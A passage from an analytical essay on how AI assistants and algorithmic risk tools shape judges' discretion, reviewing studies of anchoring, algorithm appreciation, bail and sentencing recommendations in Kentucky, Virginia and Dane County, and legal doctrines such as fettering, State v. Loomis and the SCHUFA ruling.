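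These effects complicate the earlier findings about shorter lists. Removing release on a promise to return would make that order harder to choose, and it would also make supervised release the most lenient option on the screen instead of an intermediate one. Some judges who would have chosen supervised release as a compromise might then move to monitoring. The experiments with prediction sets assumed that anyone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter one. That assumption is plausible for naming an animal in a photograph but much less so for choosing a bail order, where being in the middle is part of an option's appeal.

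### Discretion flattening

The experiments so far changed a number, a description or a list. An AI assistant can frame a choice with several pages of argument. Karin Schwartz, a California judge, thinks that such analysis could influence judges most when it contains no mistakes. Schwartz (2026), in *The art of judging in the era of AI*, calls the danger "discretion flattening", by which she means that AI-assisted analysis may obscure or narrow the space in which a judge should exercise independent judgment. The argument has five premises, some of which she leaves implicit:

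1. The law often permits more than one outcome and leaves the judge to weigh the relevant factors.
2. An AI assistant can state the law and the facts correctly, and propose a defensible outcome, in an analysis so coherent that the outcome looks inevitable.
3. A judge who reads the analysis before working through the case will tend to consider fewer of the lawful options.
4. This effect is distinctive because people tend to trust a machine's analysis more than the same reasoning from a person.
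5. Something is lost even if the order is lawful and reasonable, because the public entrusts the weighing to a judge.

Few lawyers would dispute the first premise. A small calculation shows how the second can be true. Suppose the burglary defendant has a 15 per cent chance of missing court under supervised release and a 10 per cent chance under electronic monitoring. Suppose also that supervision imposes one unit of burden and monitoring three, and that the judge thinks each percentage point of risk is as bad as *w* units of burden. In units of burden, the totals are then 15*w* + 1 for supervised release and 10*w* + 3 for monitoring. The better option is monitoring if *w* is above 0.4 and supervised release if it is below.

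Even if every fact in this example were correct and undisputed, the law might not specify *w*. If an assistant writes that monitoring is preferable "on balance", its conclusion depends on a value of *w* above 0.4, which may not appear anywhere in the text. Judges write "on balance" too, but only after doing the weighing themselves, which Schwartz equates with judging.

The third premise covers two failures. In the first, a judge may read a tidy analysis that ends in monitoring and not see that there is a choice. This judge would tell the defence lawyer that the law requires monitoring. In the second, the judge may know that supervised release is lawful and still be drawn to monitoring, because the analysis made it the natural place to start. Schwartz describes the first as flattening the perception of discretion and the second as flattening its exercise.

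The distinction affects which evidence is relevant and what might help. Anchoring experiments bear only on how judges exercise discretion, since every judge in the truck case knew that the amount was a matter of judgment. A reminder that other orders are lawful could correct a judge who had overlooked them, but there is less reason to expect it to help a judge who already knew. The similar reminder to ICE's New York officers, who may have been following their agency's wishes, changed little.

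A judge's own question may frame the choice. Schlegel, in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, warns fellow judges that AI systems tend to produce arguments for whatever conclusion a prompt implies. On this view, a judge who asks why monitoring would be enough will get a good case for monitoring, and may take it as independent confirmation. Schlegel thinks the risk is greatest when a judge consults the tool before reading the record and hearing argument. He gives no measurements, and newer models may be better at flagging loaded questions.

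### Whether machine advice carries extra authority

Schwartz acknowledges that a forceful brief or a clerk's memorandum can also make one outcome look inevitable. She replies with the fourth premise, that people give extra credence to machines. She cites *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), which is well suited to testing this premise because the researchers gave everyone the same advice and changed only its stated source.

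In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, read that the answer might be 163 pounds, and then guessed again. Some read that the figure was the average guess of earlier participants, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. The researchers measured

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess).

The average was 0.30 for advice from people and 0.45 for advice from an algorithm. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 149 in the first case and 152 in the second. The same pattern appeared when people predicted how popular songs would be and whether one stranger would find another attractive.

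Two results in the same study count against applying this finding to judges. In another experiment, national security professionals who made forecasts for a living relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which hurt their accuracy. The preference for algorithms also weakened when participants had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Both exceptions are relevant because a judge is an experienced professional with a view of the case. Schwartz cites the main finding without mentioning either exception.

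Other research finds considerable distrust of algorithms. Logg and her co-authors review experiments in which seeing an algorithm make a mistake made people less willing to choose it, even over a less accurate human. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm in a range of settings divided about equally, and that many did not change their minds when they learned more about the algorithm. In the surveys behind *Do People Like Algorithms?*, at least a third of people had a clear preference for one or the other that brief information did not change. If judges are similarly divided, AI analysis may have extra authority in some courtrooms and less authority than a clerk's memorandum in others.

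Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports a suggestion that the results conflict because people welcome algorithms when deciding for others but resist them when deciding for themselves. Judges decide for others, so this would support Schwartz. But it doesn't fit the weight-guessing experiment well, because those participants were trying to win a bonus for themselves.

Schwartz also draws on newer chatbot experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026). In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, they call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and reasoning. In their first study, 359 people answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two-thirds could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer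 to the others.

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI available | 45.8% |
| AI available and giving the right answer | 71.0% |
| AI available and giving the wrong answer | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8 per cent of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people reach the same wrong answer unaided. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a better measure of that influence, and it is still substantial. People with access to the chatbot were also 11.7 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

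A second study imposed a 30-second limit on each puzzle, which is relevant to bail courts, where hearings can be very short. The limit made people less accurate, but they did not consult the chatbot more often or follow its wrong answers more readily. In a third study, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and gave them immediate feedback, but faulty AI advice still reduced accuracy.

These results do not show that machines have more authority than people, because no group received the same answers from a human adviser. They also do not show how carefully people checked an answer before adopting it. Someone who examined the explanation and missed the flaw looks the same in the data as someone who never read it. The puzzles had correct answers, so the experiments did not test whether people surrender discretion. Schwartz says that discretion flattening is a different phenomenon, which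 cognitive surrender may amplify but need not cause. Steven Shaw told PsyPost that the experiments are a clean demonstration "rather than a complete map of AI use in the wild".

### Which links researchers have tested on judges

Experiments on judges directly support only part of the argument. An irrelevant number can change the amount a judge awards, the unit on a sentencing form can change the sentence, and describing an outcome as a loss can change how a judge sees a claim. These results make it likely that an AI assistant's proposal would draw some judges towards it even if they knew they had a choice. But the experiments by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich did not test the compromise or contrast effect, and none gave judges several pages of reasoning.

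There is less evidence that polished analysis stops judges from noticing their discretion, or that a machine's analysis influences judges more than a person's would. Logg's participants included professional forecasters but no judges, and Shaw and Nave recruited volunteers in a university laboratory and online.

One experiment could test all three claims. Researchers would give several hundred judges the burglary file. A third would receive only the file, a third would also read a memorandum recommending monitoring, attributed to a clerk, and a third would read the same memorandum attributed to an AI system. Each judge would choose an order and then list every other order that a reasonable judge could make. If the judges who read a memorandum listed fewer alternatives than those who read only the file, the memorandum would have reduced the discretion they thought they had. If they listed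 just as many but chose monitoring more often, it would have affected only how they used their discretion. Any difference between the two memorandum groups would measure how much authority or distrust the attribution to an AI system adds.

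## Recommending an outcome, and the cost of departing from it

A risk assessment tool usually gives the judge only a score, a few facts about the defendant's record and a proposed outcome, such as "detention", whereas a memorandum arguing for electronic monitoring gives reasons to weigh. Even a recommendation without reasons can change what the judge orders in the burglary case by informing the judge, setting a default or shifting blame.

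A recommendation informs the judge if it reveals something about the defendant. A judge who thought the defendant had a 10 per cent chance of missing court may raise that estimate after seeing that the tool recommends detention. A recommendation sets a default if its outcome takes effect unless the judge does something extra, such as typing a reason for an override. It shifts blame if people would treat the same mistake differently depending on what the tool had recommended. Suppose the judge releases the defendant, who then commits another burglary. If the tool recommended release, the judge can point to it and to the court or legislature that adopted it. The judge has no such excuse if the tool recommended detention, and the case file records the override.

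### How blame can change a decision

The risk of blame can change a judge's decision even when the judge learns nothing new about the defendant. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) explains this with a simple model of a judge choosing between money bail and "lenient bail", which requires no payment.

The model assumes that judges care only about criticism for visible mistakes. If a defendant on lenient bail misses court or is arrested again, the judge's reputation suffers by an amount *M*. If a defendant cannot pay money bail and stays in jail, it suffers by *J*. Misconduct after money bail costs the judge nothing, because it makes the judge's caution look justified. Write *p* for the probability of misconduct on lenient bail and *d* for the probability that money bail keeps the defendant in jail. The judge then sets money bail when

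*p* × *M* > *d* × *J*.

Suppose *p* is 20 per cent, *d* is 50 per cent, *M* is 4 and *J* is 1. Lenient bail has an expected cost of 0.8 and money bail 0.5, so the judge sets money bail. If the tool then recommends lenient bail, the judge expects to take only half the blame for any misconduct. *M* falls to 2 and the expected cost of lenient bail falls to 0.4, so the judge chooses lenient bail, even though they still think the defendant has a 20 per cent chance of misconduct.

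A harsh recommendation has the opposite effect, because a judge who ignores it takes more blame than if there had been no recommendation. Albright mentions the Milwaukee district attorney, who faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later committed a lethal crime. Critics objected in part that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

Real judges presumably also care whether a decision is right. Blame would then be one consideration among several, but it could still change the decision in a close case.

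### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Researchers testing whether a recommendation does more than inform need one that adds no new information. Kentucky came close to providing one. Pretrial officers there phoned a judge within a day of a defendant's booking into jail, described the case, and could report a risk level. They calculated the level from a 24-point checklist, on which 0 to 5 points was low, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. On 8 June 2011 a new law began to recommend lenient bail for all low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the levels. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

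Albright analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law took effect, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half from a base of 31 per cent. But the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk levels, which had been optional, so some judges may have been responding to information they had not heard before.

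Albright therefore compared defendants just below the line between moderate and high risk with those just above it. After the law, those below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Before the law, when neither group had a recommendation, the gap was already 6.5 points. Defendants above the line had a worse label and more often had felony convictions. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points.

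Part of those 6.2 points could still come from judges who had not used the risk levels before. The line between low and moderate risk helps to estimate how many there were, because the recommendation was the same on both sides of it. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 afterwards, which suggests that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). If *L* is the effect of a "moderate" label instead of a "high" one, in percentage points, then

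effect of the recommendation = 6.2 − 0.2 × *L*.

*L* can be at most 8.1, which is the whole of the old 6.5-point gap divided by 0.8. The recommendation therefore added between 4.6 and 6.2 points. Since 16 per cent of defendants just above the line got lenient bail, this is an increase of roughly 30 to 40 per cent for marginal cases.

Albright also examined people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the checklist's risk factors. Judges could easily see without a tool that these defendants were low risk, but the share who received lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent.

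These results are good evidence that recommendations do more than inform, but weaker evidence that they work by shifting blame. Overriding the recommendation took a little effort, so it may have worked partly as a default. It also came from a statute, so judges may have followed it to respect the legislature's wishes rather than to have an excuse. A recommendation that a vendor builds into its software has no such authority. The data also cover less than three months before the law, so the earlier gaps are imprecise. Albright says only that the results are consistent with a change in judges' incentives.

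The law's cut-off was a choice about how lenient bail should be. About 90 per cent of cases fell below it, but only 32 per cent of defendants had been getting lenient bail. To match existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4.

### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For nonviolent felonies, a low score produced a recommendation to divert the offender from jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just above and just below the cut-off score. Those who narrowly qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

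Judges still diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the guidelines recommended it. The scores did not change total incarceration for nonviolent offenders, because longer terms for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Age explains much of the disagreement. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them high scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 points. A sentencing judge may consider how blameworthy a teenager is as well as the risk of reoffending, so these departures look like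 mistakes only when judged by prediction alone.

The results for sex offenders are the more interesting evidence on blame. A high score on the tool used for these offenders raised the top of the recommended range and a low score left it unchanged, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Many judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have. A low score may therefore have worked as a "political shield" for judges who already wanted to be lenient. The fall is hard to explain as judges following a default, because the tool never recommended a lower sentence. However, there were relatively few of these cases, and the scores may have persuaded judges that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought.

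A judge can also use a score as a shield selectively, citing a low score that supports release and not mentioning a high one that does not. Stevenson and Doleac warn that judges may use scores strategically to advance their own aims. If so, a sentencing record that mentions the score does not show that the score influenced the sentence.

### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial avoids many of these difficulties. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first one to test a risk assessment tool in a working criminal court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for people coming to a first hearing. If the case number was even, they gave the judge a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation of either cash bail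 or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return. Otherwise the judge got no printout.

The interim data cover 1,891 cases from the first year. The groups with and without the printout were almost equal in size, and the judge ordered a signature bond in 705 cases in each. Imai and colleagues concluded that the tool had little overall effect.

That is true of the totals, but the judge did not ignore the printouts. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) gives counts from a slightly updated version of the same data that let readers separate the cases by the tool's recommendation.

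| Tool's recommendation | Judge ordered cash bail without seeing it | Judge ordered cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

Agreement with the tool rose from 69.9 to 75.5 per cent, a difference of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The judge became stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, and these changes almost cancelled out. The average effect on bail was therefore close to zero, even though the tool had a real but limited effect on individual defendants.

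The table also shows why a rate of agreement is a poor measure of influence. The judge's decisions matched about 70 per cent of the recommendations even though the judge had not seen them.

Seeing the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted cash bail as an error when the defendant would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and a signature bond as an error when the defendant would not have. On this measure, the tool alone tended to do worse than the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for so many people who did not need it, so deferring to it more would not necessarily have improved the judge's decisions.

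The trial has two important limits. It involved only one judge, who may have been unusually stubborn or compliant. It also classified decisions only by the type and amount of bail, leaving out conditions the judge could add, such as monitoring or drug testing. If a printout led the judge to add electronic monitoring to a signature bond, the data would show no change.

### Whether the trial itself affected the judge

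The comparison between odd and even cases assumes that a printout in one case does not affect the next. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt this, because one judge decided all of them. A judge who sees scores in only half of the cases may rely on them less, in order to treat defendants consistently. In one of their models, when the judge disagrees with a recommendation,

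chance of following it = *b* + *a* × (share of earlier cases with a score).

Suppose *b* is 10 per cent and *a* is 30 percentage points. A judge who sees scores in half of the cases follows 25 per cent of the recommendations they disagree with, and a judge who always sees scores follows 40 per cent. If the tool favours cash bail 10 percentage points more often than the judge does, cash bail would rise by 2.5 points in the trial (0.25 × 10) and by 4 points under full use (0.4 × 10).

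Other assumptions lead to the opposite error. If a judge stops responding after seeing too many high-risk warnings, a trial that shows only half of them will overstate the tool's effect in daily use. Frequent mistakes by the tool could also reduce the judge's trust. When Raji and Liu simulated such judges using the Dane County data, some designs changed the measured effect up to tenfold for non-white women but hardly at all for white men.

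These figures describe invented judges, so they show how the trial could mislead, not that it did. Imai and colleagues had tested whether earlier printouts influenced later decisions and found no sign that they did. Raji and Liu correctly object that the test reshuffled the order of the printouts but kept their share the same, so it could not detect an effect of the share. A better trial would also randomise the judges, so that some always see scores and others never do, but this would require many more than the one judge in the Dane County trial.

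### Scores without a recommendation

An agency worried about blame or defaults might remove the recommendation and show only the score. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether a score alone could change how people act on the same belief about risk. Their participants were 2,140 members of the US public. About half considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and the rest considered applications for government home-improvement loans.

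Some participants read only a short profile of each person. Others also saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk that the person would miss court, be arrested or fail to repay, but no suggested decision. In each group, some participants predicted the risk and others made the decision. Green and Chen kept these tasks apart because asking decision-makers to estimate risk would itself draw their attention to it. They used the average prediction for each defendant or applicant as an estimate of how risky the decision-makers thought that person was.

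If scores only inform, people who perceive the same risk should be equally likely to detain whether or not they have seen a score. Green and Chen tested this with a statistical model that can be written as

log-odds of detention = *k* + *β* × risk + *γ* × shown + *δ* × risk × shown,

where "risk" is the perceived risk and "shown" is 1 if the participant saw a score and 0 otherwise. (Their model also allowed for differences between participants and between cases.) A positive *γ* would mean that seeing a score makes people harsher at every level of risk. A positive *δ* would mean that each extra point of perceived risk counts for more.

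In the bail task, the score made participants more sensitive to increases in perceived risk, and in the loan task it made them more cautious at every level of perceived risk. Green and Chen simulated what would have happened if the scores had improved predictions without changing the weight people gave to risk. Compared with that simulation, the change in weight increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent and reduced government lending by 8.3 per cent.

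In the burglary case, monitoring was the better order only if the judge thought reducing risk by one percentage point was worth more than 0.4 units of burden. If seeing a score raised that value from 0.3 to 0.5, the judge would switch from supervised release to monitoring even with the same estimates of risk, because the score would have changed a value judgment that the law leaves to the judge.

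The bail result has another possible explanation. People's estimates of the same defendant's risk probably vary widely around the average when they don't see a score, which blurs the link between average perceived risk and detention. A score should bring those estimates closer together and make the link look stronger, even if nobody gives risk more weight. The loan result is harder to explain this way, because participants became more cautious across the whole range.

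Judges may also respond differently from the public. Green and Chen cite fieldwork in which judges often resisted risk tools because they disliked the idea of software replacing or monitoring them.

### How well judges override

When a recommendation discourages overrides, the consequences depend partly on how good those overrides would have been. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The outcome differed from the tool's recommendation in 54 per cent of cases where it recommended detention, 12 per cent where it recommended release, and 18 per cent overall.

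These rates reflect defendants' ability to pay bail as well as judges' intentions. Angelova and colleagues counted defendants as released if they got out at any point before trial, including by paying money bail, so two defendants with the same bail order could count differently because only one could afford to pay. The recommendations still appear to have affected release. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation changed from release to detention, although the printed risk score changed at the same point.

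Angelova and colleagues assessed the quality of overrides by comparing each judge with the tool at the same rate of release. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the tool had released the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. This avoids treating a lenient judge as a bad predictor. Nobody knows how the people a judge detained would have behaved, but the researchers could estimate this because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. They extended those judges' results statistically to a release rate of 100 per cent.

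On average, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the tool's would have, an increase of about 15 per cent. When they overrode the tool, nearly 70 per cent of the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random, and 90 per cent did worse than the tool. The other 10 per cent did better than the tool, but the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify them reliably.

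Better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, so a low override rate is not a sign of skill. They differed in how they used facts the tool did not have. Weaker judges, for example, gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for serious violence. Albright points out that such a reaction could come from fear of blame, since the public may scrutinize lenient judges more after an arrest like that.

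These findings seriously undermine the assumption that more overrides mean better justice, at least in that city. The law there allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so worse predictions count as worse decisions. In Virginia, by contrast, a judge who departs from the score because the defendant is 19 may be pursuing a lawful aim that the tool doesn't account for. The city's judges also had little chance to gather information beyond what the tool used. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and which prosecutors almost never attended.

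### How the effects can look both modest and large

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They stress the lack of improvement in Dane County and the high rate of overrides, and see no evidence that judges rely on the tools too much. Albright's increase of 30 to 40 per cent seems to contradict them. The review was not meant to be exhaustive and does not cite Albright or Hausman's study of immigration detention, but much of the apparent conflict comes from different ways of measuring.

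| Setting | Who decides | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky bail | Judges | A new recommendation of lenient bail | 4.6 to 6.2 points more lenient bail in marginal cases |
| Virginia sentencing | Judges | A score just low enough for a diversion recommendation | 6 points less incarceration |
| Dane County bail | One judge | A printout with scores and a recommendation | 5.6 points more agreement with the tool, no change in total cash bail |
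| US immigration detention | Officers with supervisors | Loss of the release recommendation, along with other changes | Releases fell from about 10 to about 5 per cent of decisions |

These effects are very similar in percentage points, which is partly a coincidence because they measure different things. How large a rise looks depends on the starting rate. Six points looks large in Kentucky because only 16 per cent of defendants just above the line got lenient bail, but it would look small if most of them already did.

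The average can also hide the effect on individuals. Dane County's tool recommended both harsher and milder outcomes than the judge would have chosen, and Virginia's scores lengthened some sentences and shortened others, so the changes cancelled out in the totals. Kentucky's recommendation was only ever for leniency, so its effects added up. Lenient bail rose by about 15 points even in the easiest cases, so the effect was not limited to borderline defendants.

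A tool's effect also depends on what it adds. In Dane County, the judge received scores and a recommendation together, so the trial can't separate their effects. Kentucky's judges had mostly been using the scores already, and the new law added a recommended decision for most scores. An explicit recommendation that conflicts with existing practice, as Kentucky's did, can change more decisions than a score that mostly confirms what a judge would have done.

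Departing from a recommendation is harder for some decision-makers than for others. Unlike ICE's officers, judges do not answer to a supervisor, although many face re-election or reappointment. No study has compared independent and supervised officials using the same tool.

Whether an effect is "modest" is also partly a matter of judgment. Across 22 observational studies combined, risk tools multiplied the odds of incarceration by 0.63, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as a small effect. If 30 per cent of defendants would otherwise be locked up, that ratio implies a fall to about 21 per cent, which few defendants would consider small. The better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

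The review's conclusion therefore holds for the tools' overall effect on criminal courts. It does not show that a recommendation makes little difference to the person it concerns, or that recommendations would have little effect if departing from them became harder.

### Draft rulings, draft awards and deviation alerts

Newer systems that draft rulings can make departures considerably harder. A Kentucky judge could override a recommendation in two words, but a judge who disagrees with a ten-page draft has to replace its reasons as well as its result. If signing the draft takes 20 minutes and rewriting it takes three hours, the draft is a much stronger default than a risk score, particularly for a judge with 40 more motions to decide.

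Software that drafts rulings has an obvious use in California, where judges often issue a tentative ruling before a civil hearing to tell the parties how they expect to decide. The Los Angeles County court is testing one such tool, Learned Hand's assistant. At the hearing, the losing side's lawyers can argue against the draft before it becomes final, a protection that defendants with a risk score often lack. But a judge who rejects a published tentative ruling has to change course in public.

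The American Arbitration Association went further in November 2025, when it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only on documents. Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, then a human arbitrator reviews the draft, makes any changes and signs it. Courts rarely overturn an award just because it gets the facts or the law wrong, so this human review may be the last real check on the outcome.

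Judges could be blamed differently for errors in drafts. A judge can say that a risk score was part of an official procedure, but one who signs a ruling with an invented citation is likely to be blamed personally. Fear of that embarrassment gives judges more reason to check the citations closely than to question a sensible-looking outcome whose alternatives nobody will see.

China's courts use software that flags unusual outcomes. In a December 2022 opinion on AI in the courts, the Supreme People's Court supported both systems that send judges similar past cases and alerts for judgments that deviate from the usual result. Under the opinion, AI may not decide cases in place of judges, who remain free to decline its help. But the opinion lists deviation alerts among tools for managing the courts, alongside those for preventing corruption. If managers can see an alert, the judge may have to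 explain a lawful decision to a superior.

A simple alert might compare a proposed sentence, *x*, with the average for similar cases, *m*, and flag it when

|*x* − *m*| > 2*s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely sentences vary. With an average of 24 months and a standard deviation of 4, the system would flag anything below 16 or above 32 months. If judges avoid alerts by staying well inside that range, their new sentences will vary less. Once the database includes them, *s* might fall to 3, and the system would then flag anything below 18 or above 30. A sentence of 17 months would have become suspicious without any change in the law. This example is invented, but the process could occur in any system that learns what is normal from judges who are trying to look normal. Alerts can also catch bribery, prejudice and plain mistakes, so the loss of variation is not always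 a loss of justice.

Reliable figures on how often judges or arbitrators change AI drafts are hard to find, and a single rate would be difficult to interpret. If an arbitrator accepts the outcome in 95 of 100 draft awards, the drafts may have been right, or the arbitrator may have found it too much trouble to disagree. Counting edits to the wording would not show which, because an arbitrator can rewrite every paragraph without changing the outcome. The Dane County trial was informative because it also included decisions the judge made without seeing the recommendation.

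It may also matter whether judges see a recommendation before or after forming their own view. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which participants judged simulated legal cases from testimony, with an AI assessment that was sometimes wrong. When the assessment was wrong, participants were more accurate if they had given their own judgment before seeing it. When it was right, seeing it first seemed to help in the first experiment, but the advantage was not statistically significant in the larger second experiment. To measure the influence of its drafts, a court could therefore ask judges to record a provisional outcome before opening them, then count how often the signed ruling differs.

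## How the law treats influence before the decision

If a court found that its AI drafts had changed a third of its judges' provisional outcomes, none of those rulings would obviously be unlawful. Many legal rules require only that the right person make the decision. Under such a rule, the order detaining the burglary defendant is valid because the judge signed it, even if the judge read only a summary and a recommendation. Other rules let a court examine how the judge or official reached the decision. Some of the oldest of these concern ministers and their policies.

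### Fettering and dictation

English administrative law forbids officials to fetter their discretion, which means tying it in advance to a rule that allows no exceptions. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971). A statute allowed the Board of Trade, a government department, to pay grants towards new industrial equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each, so it received no grant for them.

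The company lost in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Lord Reid accepted that a department with many similar applications will almost certainly develop a policy, perhaps one precise enough to call a rule. That was lawful as long as the department would still listen to "anyone with something new to say", and the Board had listened to British Oxygen before refusing.

A tool that never recommends release is also a precise policy. On paper it would often pass Lord Reid's test, because an officer who can override the tool can still listen to new arguments. Whether officers do listen is a question of fact, and the plaintiffs in *Velesaca* needed years of release figures to make their case. A tool that removes an option entirely is easier to challenge. If the court's software can't register electronic monitoring, the judge can hear a new argument for it but can't act on it. An applicant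 must also know that a policy exists before arguing for an exception. British Oxygen knew about the £25 limit, but people ICE detained in the summer of 2017 could hardly have known that the agency had edited its tool.

An official also may not let someone else dictate the decision. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the housing minister had the power to let a company dig gravel on farmland, but followed a policy of refusing unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that the statute gave to the housing minister. By analogy, an office that releases people only when its software recommends release has handed the decision to whoever set the software's thresholds.

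Dictation is hard to prove. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), a man facing deportation alleged that, before the Board of Immigration Appeals ruled on his case, the US Attorney General had circulated a list of people he wanted to deport. The US Supreme Court held that the Board had to decide "according to its own understanding and conscience", and gave the man a chance to prove his allegation. Board members testified that they had made up their own minds, and in 1955 the Court accepted a finding that they had. Pepinsky's patrol officers could also have testified in good faith that they had made up their own minds.

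Appeal courts apply a similar principle to judges. In the United States, a trial judge who has discretion but doesn't recognise it, or refuses to use it, has generally made an error that an appeal court can correct. This rule covers one of the two failures Schwartz describes, where the judge overlooks the choice. In the other, the judge knows about the choice but is still drawn to the AI's proposal, and the order will normally stand.

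### The risk score in *State v. Loomis*

The best-known American ruling on a risk score concerns sentencing. Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. According to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, Loomis said he had driven it only after the shooting, and he pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. The presentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk. The judge cited the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison.

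Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He said he could not test the scores' accuracy because the company kept its method secret. He also objected that the scores described people like him rather than him as an individual, and that they took account of his sex.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected these arguments in July 2016. *Criminal Law Recent Case* (2017), a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, sets out part of the reasoning. The court found that using gender made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge took his gender into account. It also found that he could have denied or explained the information the tool used, because it all came from public records and his own answers. But being able to correct an input, such as a wrong arrest date, doesn't let a defendant object that the tool gives arrest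 dates too much weight.

The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge may consider it when deciding whether the person can be supervised safely in the community, but it must not be "determinative", and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Presentence reports with COMPAS scores must carry warnings, including that the scores rest on group data and that the method is secret. Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* adds that the court was concerned about how the risk factors correlate with race and noted that Wisconsin had not calibrated the tool for its own population.

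*Loomis* regulates how a score may influence a sentence, but its test is easy to pass. Suppose a case could reasonably end in probation or prison, and a high score leads the judge to choose prison. The judge can truthfully list the seriousness of the offence and an earlier conviction as independent reasons. If the score had been low, the same judge could have listed a steady job and a supportive family as reasons for probation. Independent reasons show that the judge could have reached the same result without the score, not that the judge would have.

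Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, and worried that the majority used the two words interchangeably. A judge may be unable to tell whether they are considering a score or relying on it. The warnings are also a weak remedy, because they list general defects without indicating how far to discount a particular score.

### When a score counts as the decision

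European data protection law can treat an automated score as the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision signed by a human would seem to fall outside that wording.

The EU's Court of Justice took a different view in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied unfavourable information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it told her the score and the general method but kept the weights secret. It argued that the banks made the decisions and it only informed them.

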